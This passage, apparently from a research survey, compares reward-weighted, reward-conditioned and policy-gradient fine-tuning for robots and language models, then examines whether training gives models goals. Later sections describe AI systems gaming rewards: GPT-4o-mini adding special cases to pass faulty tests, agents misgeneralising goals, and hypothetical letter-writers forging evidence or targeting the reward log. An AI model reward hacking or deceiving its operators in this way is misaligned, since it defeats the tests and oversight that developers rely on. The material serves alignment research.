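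On diverse laundry and espresso, the two hardest tasks, the final policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the policy after step 3. Its failure rate fell by about half, apparently relative to the same baseline. The step 3 policy had already trained with advantage labels, so the doubling measures what practice and corrections added, not the difference between conditioning and plain imitation. The final policy also clearly beat a version trained only by imitation, but that version had no practice data. None of the main comparisons isolates the effect of the labels by giving plain imitation the same practice data.

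Amin and colleagues measured throughput on two tasks over two rounds of training. For T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts per round without human corrections, and throughput rose by half. For boxes, they collected 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections per round, and throughput dropped at first but ended at twice its starting level. In a third test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the step-3 policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

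The comparison on T-shirts and shorts also included policies trained with AWR and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Both used the same practice data as the final RECAP policy, but they had far lower throughput than that policy and improved little on the one from step 3. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO was stable only with a limit on its updates so tight that it learned little.

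Amin and colleagues consider the data slightly favourable to the other methods, since a RECAP policy had collected it. But AWR started from a model without the advantage-labelled pretraining, so it differed from RECAP in more than the final step. They argue that weighting does worse because it effectively discards much of the data. This is plausible, but a comparison on one task with different starting models doesn't establish it.

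### Weighting with a better critic

Several months later, a different group (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result in *ALOE*. They kept advantage weighting but changed how they estimated the advantages. They started from an earlier Physical Intelligence model and tested four tasks on real robots. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for each method and for the policy trained only to imitate the initial demonstrations. They tested each final policy 60 times per task.

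| Method | Phone packing | Laundry | Sorting | Phone assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of initial demonstrations | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Filtering (successes only) | 43 | 43 | 82 | 55 |
| AWR | 65 | 52 | 80 | 80 |
| RECAP | – | – | – | 70 |
| ALOE | 80 | 59 | 87 | 95 |

On phone assembly, AWR succeeded six more times out of 60 than RECAP, which could easily be chance. The version of RECAP tested also differed somewhat from the original. Its starting model had no advantage-labelled pretraining, and only human corrections and the top 10% of actions counted as positive. So each group tested the other's approach from a starting point that didn't suit it especially well.

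ALOE differs from the AWR baseline mainly in its critic, the network that estimates values. The baseline's critic learns how well attempts from a given situation turned out on average across old policies, human corrections and other data. ALOE's critic takes a specific sequence of up to 50 movements as input and estimates how well the attempt will turn out if the current policy continues from there. This critic is a small group of estimators, and ALOE uses their lowest estimate, so an action gets a low value when the estimates differ widely.

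Yang and colleagues removed these features while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. On laundry, success fell from 58.7% to 50.3% when the critic no longer saw the movements, and to 45.0% when it also went back to average outcomes of past attempts. Each change is within the margin of error for 60 attempts, though both are in the same direction. Removing the limits on how large or small the weights could become had a smaller effect, lowering success by two to five points on the three tasks tested.

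A poor critic can make weighting worse than filtering. When the sorting task used objects that weren't in the training data, filtering succeeded 62.5% of the time, AWR 38.8% and ALOE 68.8%. In phone packing, filtering completed 86.1 tasks per hour, AWR 82.9 and ALOE 92.5. That AWR was slightly slower than filtering fits Amin and colleagues' observation that AWR produces slow policies.

### Dense rewards and a floor under the weights

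Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, also use exponential advantage weights but train only on recorded data. They cut each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, which splits a task such as putting a bowl in a drawer into several smaller goals. A completed segment gets a reward spread over its steps and a bonus at the end, and an incomplete one gets a penalty. For failed attempts, they use a vision-language model to judge which segments succeeded.

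They add an ordinary imitation loss on the successful demonstrations. The sum of the two losses is again a weighted likelihood, in which an action from a successful demonstration has the weight

λ₁ exp(A/β) + λ₂

where A is its advantage and the two λs are constants. (They also cap the exponential.) The second term puts a floor under the weight, so a demonstrated action still counts even if the critic rates it badly.

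On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, a policy trained on a few demonstrations succeeded 77.1% of the time and reached 97.1% after OGPO. Plain imitation of the full set of demonstrations reached 96.9%, and PPO, which started from the same weak policy but trained it by trial and error in the simulator, reached 98.0%. On MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated arm tasks, OGPO raised an older model's success rate from 50.8% to 81.0%, and PPO reached 85.8%.

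OGPO also adds rewards for intermediate goals and learns from failed attempts, so the weights alone do not account for these gains. A comparison with an equal number of training steps comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. After 3,000 steps, the older model succeeded on 93.6% and 92.3% of attempts in two groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 80.0% and 81.2% with plain imitation. Removing either the weighted loss or the imitation loss made the results worse.

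OGPO also made a policy better at recovering from disturbances. When Gao and colleagues reversed the gripper's commands for 20 steps mid-task, the OGPO policy succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a policy trained by imitation on the full set of demonstrations. When they changed the camera position, the OGPO policy did slightly worse than the imitation policy, at 61.5% compared with 62.8%.

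### Exponential, linear or no weights

Most of these experiments change the data, the critic and the weights together. Lee, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control*, set up a narrower contrast with a model that generates a whole path for a robot in one pass. They define an unweighted version and two weighted ones. With r for the return of a recorded path, the weights are

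exp((r − median) / (β × MAD)) and (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where MAD is the median distance of the returns from their median. The purpose of the linear weights is to check whether a gain comes from the exponential form or from any preference for good paths.

For the first shop's letters, the linear weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, which again gives a split of 71% polite and 29% documented. The exponential formula fails because 70% of the letters have a return of 0, so the median and the MAD are both 0. It works only when returns vary among ordinary examples, so it would also fail on robot data in which most attempts have a return of 0.

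For each recorded path, the model generates several candidates, and training moves only the nearest one closer to that path. With enough candidates and a large enough network, every recorded path has a matching candidate, so the loss is zero whatever the weights are. The weights affect the result only because the number of candidates and the network's capacity are limited, and they don't produce the tilted distribution exactly.

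On the locomotion benchmarks, the planner scores a batch of generated paths with a learned reward model and executes the best one, so even the unweighted version benefits from a reward when it acts. Because this selection can make up for much of the reward information missing from unweighted training, a small difference between weighting schemes would not mean that rewards are unimportant.

### Why the rankings conflict

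Conditioning outperformed weighting in the language experiments, on Amin and colleagues' laundry task, and in Zhou and Levine's simulated tasks, but Yang and colleagues found weighting at least as good. Policy gradients performed best on images, badly on the real laundry task, and narrowly best in simulation. These studies differ in so many ways that no single cause will explain all the results, but experiments support some of the possible causes.

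Critic quality is the best-supported explanation for weighting's mixed record. An exponential weight magnifies the critic's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. On phone assembly, AWR and RECAP used the same kind of critic, and switching between weighting and conditioning changed success by ten points. Improving the critic while keeping the weighting added another 15 points. Yang and colleagues' removal tests on laundry also support this explanation. Critic quality can't explain the language results, where the rewards came directly from a classifier or a rule.

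The number of rounds also changed which method did better within the phone-packing task. Filtering led AWR by 55% to 40% after four rounds but trailed it by 43% to 65% after five. Stopping early would also have been misleading in the box task, where RECAP showed a loss of throughput after its first round. Korbak and colleagues trained only once on a fixed collection of text, so the effect of mild weights could not compound. More rounds might have helped RWR there, but this is conjecture, and on images RWR did worse than policy gradients despite many rounds.

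Two studies partly tested whether the reward arrives often enough to be useful. When Gao and colleagues removed the rewards for intermediate goals, performance dropped more than with any other change to the reward. Yang and colleagues found that success in phone packing rose from 70% to 85% when the critic passed value back over 50 movements at a time instead of one. Both results show that weighting works better when the critic can identify which part of an attempt went well. Neither study tested conditioning with the same improvements, so conditioning might have gained just as much.

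The source of the data is the most likely explanation for the policy-gradient results. Policy gradients learn from the current model's own samples, which were easy to produce for Black and colleagues' images and for the simulated robots. Amin and colleagues instead trained PPO on a fixed set of attempts by other policies and by people, and it had to make very small updates to stay stable. The three results fit this explanation well, but no one varied the data source while keeping the task the same.

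The strength of the weights also remains a conjectured explanation, despite the arithmetic on toxicity. It might explain the slow robots as well. RECAP's critic expresses values as fractions of a task's longest duration, so if the longest duration is 200 seconds, a movement that saves one second has an advantage of 0.005. At β = 0.1, its exponential weight is only 5% higher than that of an average movement, whereas a label gives it full credit as long as its advantage passes the threshold. Lowering β would amplify such small differences, but it would also let a single large error by the critic dominate training.

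The results probably also depend on how much useful information the bad examples contain. Sentences that a toxicity classifier marks down still contain grammar and facts, and filtering out whole documents loses these along with the insults. Conditioning on labels keeps them, which would explain why it preserved more capability than filtering did in the personal-data and code-style tasks. A robot's failed grasp may contain less useful information, and in the sorting task, filtering did as well as AWR. If this is right, labels have the biggest advantage over weights and filters when bad examples contain a lot of useful information that good ones lack. Testing this would require a single dataset with a controlled share of bad examples, the same starting model for every method, and weights and labels of equal strength.

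## What it means for a trained model to have a goal

A letter-writer that gets a refund nearly every time may be pursuing refunds, or it may just have picked up the habits of customers who got them. Its average reward is the same either way. People who argue over whether training gives a model a goal also tend to mean different things by the word:

- The training goal is whatever the training objective favours. For plain maximum likelihood this is a match with the data, and for weighted training a match with the tilted distribution.
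- An as-if goal is a quantity that an observer can describe the model's behaviour as maximising.
- An internal goal is an outcome that the model represents in its own computation and chooses its outputs to bring about. A letter-writer with refunds as an internal goal would work out what different letters are likely to earn and pick its words accordingly.

Most of the disagreement is about internal goals. Nobody disputes the training goal, because the developer wrote it down, and as-if goals are so easy to find that finding one proves very little.

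### Reading a reward off a trained model

The tilted distribution is q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log [q(x) / p(x)] + constant

where the constant, β log Z, is the same for every output. An observer can apply this formula to any original model p and any tuned model q, however the tuning came about. The result is a reward for which q is exactly the best model, given a charge of β for each unit of divergence from p. The only requirement is that q never produces anything to which p gives zero probability, and language models normally give every text at least a tiny probability.

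Weighting at β = 1 changes the percentages of the three kinds of letter from 70/25/5 to 40/39/21. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old percentages are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. Adding 0.56 to each recovers the refunds of 0, 1 and 2.

Suppose a faulty disk damages the original letter-writer, which then writes 90% angry, 5% polite and 5% documented letters. The formula gives these types rewards of 0.25, −1.61 and 0. The damaged model maximises this reward as perfectly as the weighted model maximises refunds, but nobody chose the reward, and it contains no information beyond the shares of each letter type before and after the damage.

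The implied reward also depends on choices the observer makes. Assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 halves all the rewards, so a strong preference with a large penalty for divergence looks the same as a weak preference with a small one. The choice of p matters even more. If p writes the three kinds of letter equally often, a model that simply copies the archive has an implied reward 1.03 higher for an angry letter than for a polite one, and 2.64 higher than for a documented one, so by this standard even pure imitation has a goal.

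Describing a trained model as having a goal is informative when the description is much simpler than the behaviour. Suppose a model is trained to write letters seeking refunds, and a single function of the refund accounts for how training changed its letters about kettles, washing machines and a hundred other products. An observer can then use that function to predict the letters about the next product. But the rule "attach the evidence" might predict them equally well.

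### Changing the situation

A stronger test is to change the situation so that the old behaviour no longer produces the outcome, and see whether the model keeps the behaviour or changes it to produce the outcome. Suppose the shop stops accepting receipts and photographs and pays only customers who book an inspection, and each complaint given to the model now mentions the new rule. Without further training, one model might keep the old behaviour and go on attaching photographs, while another might start booking inspections, which still gets customers paid.

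Neuroscientists use a similar test to separate habits from goal-directed actions. They train an animal to work for food, let it eat until it is full, and check whether it keeps working.

With a letter-writer, the result can be misleading. The model may keep attaching photographs because it didn't understand the rule or can't write a booking request, so the tester should check both abilities separately. It may also switch merely out of habit, because the archive contains customers who dealt with a similar change of rules. Trying several unfamiliar changes makes this explanation less likely.

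A model may seek a refund because it is imitating a customer who wants one. To check this, a tester can write a prompt about a customer who wants only an apology. If the model then stops seeking refunds, the goal came from the prompt. A goal that belongs to the model should affect its output under many prompts, including some that give it no reason to seek a refund.

### A measure of goal-directedness

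Matt MacDermott and colleagues put a number on as-if goals in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They take a utility function, which scores outcomes in the way a reward does, and ask how well the assumption that a system pursues it predicts what the system does. For a single choice among n options, the predictions come from

m(x) = exp(k u(x)) / Σ exp(k u(x))

where u is the utility and k says how strongly the system is supposed to pursue it. Among all policies with the same mean utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the utility it achieves. The measure is the average of log m(x) over the system's real choices, at the best-fitting k, minus the same average for blind guessing. A score of 0 means that the supposed goal is no help in predicting the system, and the maximum is log n.

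With the refund as the utility and three kinds of letter, the maximum score is 1.10, which a model would reach by writing only documented claims. The model tilted at β = 0.5 scores 0.11, and the model tilted at β = 0.2 scores 0.95. If the shop paid the same refund for every letter, no model could score above 0, because a choice that doesn't affect the refund can't be evidence that the model is pursuing it.

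For decisions over many steps, they use soft value iteration, which works as follows when the next situation depends only on the present situation and action:

1. Start from the last step and work backwards. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the average value of the situations it can lead to.
2. Set the value of a situation to (1/k) log Σ exp(k × value of each action). This is a smoothed maximum, because the policy is still partly random later on.
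3. Predict each action with a probability proportional to exp(k × its value).
4. Adjust k until the predictions fit the observed behaviour best. The fit is a concave function of k, so gradient ascent finds the global maximum.

The method does not require an explicit causal model of the environment. It also works when the utility function is unknown, by searching for the one that fits best.

That search needs limits, because if any function of the letter's kind is allowed, the plain copy of the archive scores 0.35 and the model tilted at β = 0.5 scores only 0.12. The copy looks about three times as goal-directed only because it is more predictable. The measure is more useful when the utility can depend only on outcomes and the test covers many situations, including changed ones. Otherwise, a habit that always happens to produce the refund would score as highly as real pursuit of the refund.

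### Predictors and the characters they write

In 2022 the pseudonymous author janus proposed thinking of a language model trained on plain prediction as a simulator. The argument for saying that such a model has no goals of its own runs roughly like this:

1. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text that already exists, and its loss depends only on the probability it gave to that token.
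2. Its predictions never change what comes next in the text, so no update favours steering events towards a particular outcome.
3. To predict well, it has to continue a letter from someone who wants a refund, a reply from someone who wants to refuse it, and a weather report that wants nothing.
4. The goals that show up in its output therefore belong to the characters it writes, and the network has none.

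Janus compares a network to the laws of physics, which determine how people move without having their aims, and which also apply to rocks. Similarly, one network can write both sides of a dispute and stop writing either character when the scene changes.

Another pseudonymous author, porby, develops the idea in *FAQ* under the name "goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system must meet two conditions. A random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being that of a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction, and the system cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its preferences concern only which output should follow which input.

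To show why both conditions are necessary, porby imagines a machine with a switch that makes it either do nothing or try to cause as much harm as possible. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, but one of its two settings is disastrous. A language model's prompt works like a switch with an enormous number of positions, very few of which produce anything like the harmful machine.

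The first two steps of the argument hold for a fixed archive and for a single round of weighted training, which amounts to prediction on a different archive. Step 2 fails once a developer adds the model's own letters to the data, because its outputs then affect its later training. Strong weighting weakens porby's first condition, which depends on harmful behaviour being rare.

*FAQ* discusses a case close to weighted training, in which a second predictor trains on the outputs of a first one that was asked for strong chess moves. porby thinks the second would probably still be goal-agnostic if its training also covered plenty of ordinary text. If it trained only on chess, there would be much more room for unconditional preferences, but porby still wouldn't expect a chess-obsessed maximiser, because the model is imitating.

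The main objection to the move from step 3 to step 4 is that a model can't predict a determined customer's next sentence without working out, at least roughly, what such a customer would do to get the money. This can take more skill than writing the letter did. If a customer states the total before listing the items, for example, the model has to infer from the total what the customer already knew. A good predictor therefore contains mechanisms for pursuing outcomes, which a suitable prompt activates. janus and porby both accept this, and porby says that a model asked for strong chess play acts as though it had preferences about the board.

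A network with a low prediction loss could also contain an internal goal. Some part of it might direct the rest of the computation towards its own end and predict accurately only because this serves that end. One argument against this is that predicting the next token is a very short-term task, whereas gaining power mostly helps with long-term aims. This makes such a part less likely, but the training loss alone can't rule it out.

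As-if goals are so easy to attribute that they also create a difficulty for porby's second condition. An observer can credit any model with a preference for the letters it writes, and letters have effects in the world. In the comments under *FAQ*, porby points to an observable difference. A system with unconditional preferences about the world takes intermediate steps towards satisfying them, while a goal-agnostic system does so only if someone has conditioned it to act as an agent. Checking for such steps is close to the test with different prompts.

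A powerful system would not be safe just because it lacked goals. One commenter describes a system that causes irreversible damage by accident because it has no reason of its own to check the consequences of its actions. porby agrees that this could happen and counts it as accidental misuse by people. porby puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributes 75–80% of that to misuse.

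### A prior updated on evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) defends a similar conclusion for models tuned with a reward. It starts with the case where there is no KL penalty, in which the model with the highest mean reward puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several if they tie. This collapse would occur even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. Researchers have seen milder forms of it, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

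Adding the penalty changes the optimum to the tilted distribution q, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model p is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and q is the posterior. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β KL(m‖q), as in the derivation of the exponential weight. Training with the penalty is therefore variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a model can represent.

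Korbak and colleagues then ask which part of the method makes it work. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as the standard method. One of them, Generative Distributional Control, minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q‖m), as weighted maximum likelihood does. They conclude that distribution matching, rather than reward maximisation, explains the method's success, so it is better to think of the tuned model as a generative model than as an agent choosing the best action. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends this view and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching.

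Separating the choice of target from the way of reaching it lets a developer ask whether a bad result came from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. A developer can also reach the same target without training. To get the tilted distribution at β = 0.5, they could take letters from the original model, keep every documented claim, 13.5% of the polite requests and 1.8% of the angry letters, and discard the rest. About one letter in ten survives, and the survivors are 13% angry letters, 35% polite requests and 52% documented claims. Nobody would say that the original model had acquired a goal, since the filter does all the selection. Yet the surviving letters have the same distribution as those of a network trained to the exact optimum, so a developer can't tell from the distribution where the selection took place.

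The argument's weakness is that strong tilting behaves like maximisation. In Bayesian terms, each round at β = 1 adds an independent piece of evidence for high refunds. As the evidence accumulates, the posterior approaches the collapsed distribution that the penalty was supposed to prevent. If the archive contains fabricated letters, they come to dominate the output, and describing the result as a posterior rather than a maximiser does not change how much money the shop loses.

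The evidence also differs from evidence in ordinary inference, where its strength depends on facts and more of it brings beliefs closer to the truth. Here the developer sets the strength by choosing β, and there is no hidden fact about the letters for the model to discover. The Bayesian and reward-maximising readings describe the same optimum, so both concern as-if goals and leave open what the network computes.

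Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their account takes the reward as given, although reward models are imperfect and tuned models can exploit their errors. It also offers little guidance for choosing training settings, and they say that it doesn't yet explain why mean reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The tilted distribution does produce this pattern in one simple case. If rewards under p follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so

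gain in reward = σ √(2 KL)

This holds for the exact optima, and a training run need not pass through them.

### Learning from one's own attempts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, wrote a comment about the difference between predicting old data and reinforcing new samples. He posted it under *Decision transformer tool AIs are secret agent AIs*, a post by the pseudonymous author gwern. In this debate, a tool AI is one that answers requests without pursuing aims, and the title describes Decision Transformers as agents that only look like tools.

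Schulman argues that a model fitted to offline data has to simulate goal-directed agents to achieve a high likelihood, so it is somewhat goal-directed itself. But he describes maximum likelihood as "mostly concerned with covering all possibilities", so it puts little emphasis on goal-directed reasoning. Repeatedly reinforcing a model's own samples improves quality but reduces diversity, and he concludes that it makes the model more goal-directed.

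The letter example supports the part about quality and diversity, since five weighted rounds almost eliminate the angry letters. But a single round with suitably stronger weights has the same optimum, and training on the model's own letters without selection would leave it unchanged on average. So in the simplest case, the change comes from the strength of the selection, and the source of the letters has no effect.

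Less diversity is also weak evidence of a goal. A model that sends the same successful letter to everyone has no diversity, and it gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure when refunds are the utility. If the shop changes its rules, the model might keep sending that letter even if it no longer gets refunds.

There are better reasons to think that training on a model's own attempts matters. When the model writes "I enclose my receipt" for customers who have none, the shop replies that the envelope was empty. Training on such exchanges corrects the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and the model learns what effects its sentences have. The model also encounters its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. When a claim takes several letters, training credits the early letters with what the improved model can achieve in the later ones. These effects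 make a model better at bringing about outcomes, which is closer to having an internal goal than a loss of diversity is. Schulman's comment is a few sentences long and cites no experiments, so it is best to treat it as an experienced researcher's hypothesis.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

If training does produce an internal goal, that goal may not be reward, as Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a policy-gradient method, the reward multiplies the parameter updates. Rewarding an action strengthens whatever computation produced it, and several different computations can produce the same action. A letter-writer might enclose a receipt because it has a habit of enclosing receipts, because it models what persuades shops, or because it represents the number in the developer's log and tries to raise it. The reward strengthens all three equally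 as long as they lead to the same letters. High reward therefore doesn't imply that the trained model has reward as its goal.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as a model that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimiser would rather get the reward without eating than eat without the reward. For the letter-writer, suppose the developer reads the refunds from the shop's ledger. One letter would get the customer's money back but leave no entry in the ledger, and another would record a refund that nobody receives. A reward optimiser would write the second letter. The definition doesn't require the model to contain an explicit representation of reward or a search for it, so this too is a test of behaviour in changed situations.

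The argument applies at least as well to weighted maximum likelihood, where the reward also only scales updates. It applies less directly to reward conditioning, because the model receives the reward as an input and must represent it somehow if it uses the label at all. But asking the model for a refund of 2 still doesn't determine whether it aims at the money, the ledger entry, or the kind of letter that used to accompany both.

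*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it asks readers for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. The clearest cases are systems designed to search for reward by predicting the reward of several possible plans and carrying out the best one. In a September 2023 note, Turner limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn without an explicit world model for planning.

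This restriction may leave out more than it seems to, because a model-free training method can produce a network that plans internally if planning earns more reward than habits do. Such a network might also contain enough information about its training to represent the scoring process. Training would then tend to favour the rule "raise the number in the log", because that rule gives the rewarded answer whenever the log and the task disagree, while every other rule occasionally loses reward.

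How strongly training favors the log over the task depends on how often the two disagree. If every refund appears in the ledger, training never distinguishes the two goals, and the network learns whichever is easier. If a proxy reward has exploitable errors, the two do disagree, and each error the model finds strengthens the computations that put the log first. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, though his critics' replies show that it could in capable models.

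### Are conditioned models safer?

In 2022 Sam Marks made a safety case for agents built by asking a generative model for high reward. The developer trains the model on human attempts at a task, then asks it for a high-scoring attempt, and can later add the model's own attempts to the data. Marks drew an analogy to image generation. Searching for the picture that a cat classifier scores highest produces a jumble of whiskers and ears, while asking a generative model for a picture captioned "cat" produces a normal cat.

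He listed several advantages for a model trained only on human attempts. It doesn't have to explore during training, so it can't break anything while learning. People's behaviour also reflects values that the reward leaves out. If no one in the data ever knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to knock one over, even if doing so would save time. And the model should produce few novel behaviours, including unwelcome ones such as deceiving its operators or resisting being switched off. But its performance can't rise much above that of the best people in the data.

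Adding the model's own attempts removes that limit but also weakens the protection. Marks hoped that new behaviours would spread slowly enough for people to notice and penalise them. At the start, a reviewer who reads 200 letters from the archive with one fabricated letter in 1,000 has an 18% chance of seeing a fabrication. After one round at β = 1, the chance is about 90%, and the letters are still getting better by the developers' standards. The developers would therefore have time to act, provided the reviewer can recognise a forgery that fooled the shop. Marks also suggested always taking a fixed share of the data, perhaps half, from people.

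He compared three ways to choose the request:

- Asking for one fixed, satisfactory reward gives something like a satisficer, a system that settles for good enough.
- Asking for a fixed percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, raises the target as the model improves. Marks preferred this option and regarded it as a way to build a quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction of a trusted distribution.
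- Drawing the requested reward with a probability that grows exponentially gives the tilted distribution. Marks considered this much more aggressive, because a very high reward can make an action likely even if people hardly ever took it.

The third option has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as Marks pointed out, so his worry also applies to that standard method. The second option is a quantilizer only if the request also covers everything above the chosen percentile.

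The table shows these options applied to the archive with fabricated letters. In each round, the model trains only on the previous round's output. The "best half" and "best 5%" rows use the quantilizer version of the percentile target.

| Target | Fabricated after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund of exactly 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The best half | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
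| The best 5% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1% | 24% | 74% |

The gentle percentile target supports Marks's preference, because no letter can more than double its share in one round. But targeting the best 5%, as in his example of the 95th percentile, does worse than exponential weighting by the third round. The strictness of the target matters at least as much as its type. The fixed request does best here only because the developer happens to know what an honest letter can earn.

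Marks described his arguments as suggestive sketches and proposed experiments to test them, but reported no results. One of his own objections was that a model may behave in new ways on unfamiliar inputs, although he took some comfort from image generators that still drew normal-looking pictures from gibberish prompts. Harmful behaviour may also be so close to ordinary behaviour that a small change in the distribution is enough to produce it. For example, an honest claim and a forged one can differ by a single attachment. After enough training on the model's own attempts, deception could come to look both normal and highly rewarded.

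He also considered that a network could imitate people by internally planning three steps ahead in a learned model of the world, and that a small change in training might turn this into four steps, with effects that are hard to foresee. He thought four steps would still look fairly human if three did. His approach also does not rule out a network that pursues an internal goal and behaves well during training only because that serves the goal. He thought the likelihood of this probably depends on the architecture.

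## Behaviour in situations outside the training data

A letter-writer can win refunds by following the rule "attach the evidence" or the rule "get the money", and its success on ordinary complaints doesn't reveal which rule it learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games with the same ambiguity and then changed the games. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, agents trained with PPO generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

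In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training.

An agent that ignores the coin still often reaches it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with 100,000 training levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The gap may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava, since the agent didn't seek out the coin. A developer who used reward to select only the successful episodes would keep more than half of this agent's attempts, and nearly all of them would be consistent with both "run right" and "get the coin".

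More varied training helped, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, and when they varied its position around that corner during training, the agents still used the corner as a guide unless the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

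Two other games had different ambiguities:

- Agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- Agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

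"Run right" is an as-if goal, and it predicts behaviour in the changed levels far better than "get the coin" does. It is less clear that the network contains an internal goal. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the reward, so no single goal explains both.

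### Honest answers with traces of cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether keeping only good outcomes in the training data prevents a model from learning to reward hack, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. In their programming problems, one of the visible test cases is wrong. An honest solution fails that test, while a hack adds a special case to pass it.

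1. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, using another language model as a judge and checking by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, either with the original instruction or without it.
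4. They tested the results on new problems of the same kind.

Hacking fell when the instruction was kept but rose above its level before training when the instruction was removed, even though every training example ended in an honest solution. The examples also contained the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%.

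The formula for tilted distributions helps explain this. Let p(x) be the model's distribution under the plain prompt and p⁺(x) its distribution under the instruction to pass the tests. After filtering, the training target is p⁺(x)/Z for honest solutions and zero for hacks. Relative to the plain model, each honest solution therefore has the weight

p⁺(x) / p(x)

The developer meant to use only the weights 0 and 1, but the hidden factor gives more weight to whatever the instruction made more likely, including thoughts about passing tests.

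However, a model that fitted this target exactly would never hack, so the increase must come from imperfect learning. Suppose a letter-writing model normally considers how the shop checks receipts in 10% of its drafts. It forges evidence in 30% of those drafts and 1% of the rest, or 3.9% overall. When told to get the money by any means, it considers the checks in 60% of its honest drafts. The developer then trains it on these honest drafts with the instruction removed. If the model learns to consider the checks in 60% of drafts but is still as likely to forge evidence after doing so, and as likely to forge it otherwise, its forgery rate rises to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01, about 18%.

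The results for other models are consistent with this explanation. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. Presumably those two already considered hacks often, so the examples taught them more about rejecting hacks. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly, and Azarbal agreed with a commenter that this would be valuable.

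Turner regards the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Another commenter pointed out that training on a line of reasoning clearly makes it more frequent, but could do so through a different computation from the one that originally produced it. The experiment measured only text, so it cannot establish the model's internal goal. It does show that a developer can specify the training goal correctly, test on the same kind of problem, and still get more of the behaviour that the filter removed.

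### Traits that spread beyond the examples

Filtering can also miss a trait that the text never mentions. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family. They also found it with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

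*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices without changing the original parameters. Outsiders can't easily check this for the OpenAI models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning also doesn't fully explain the hacking result, since GPT-4o-mini's examples raised hacking in other models compared with ordinary training on the same examples.

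A preference for cats is not a goal in the sense of an outcome the model tries to bring about, but the mechanism behind it matters for weighting. If weights depend only on visible content, two texts with the same content get the same weight, so maximum likelihood training still copies any other regularities that come from their source.

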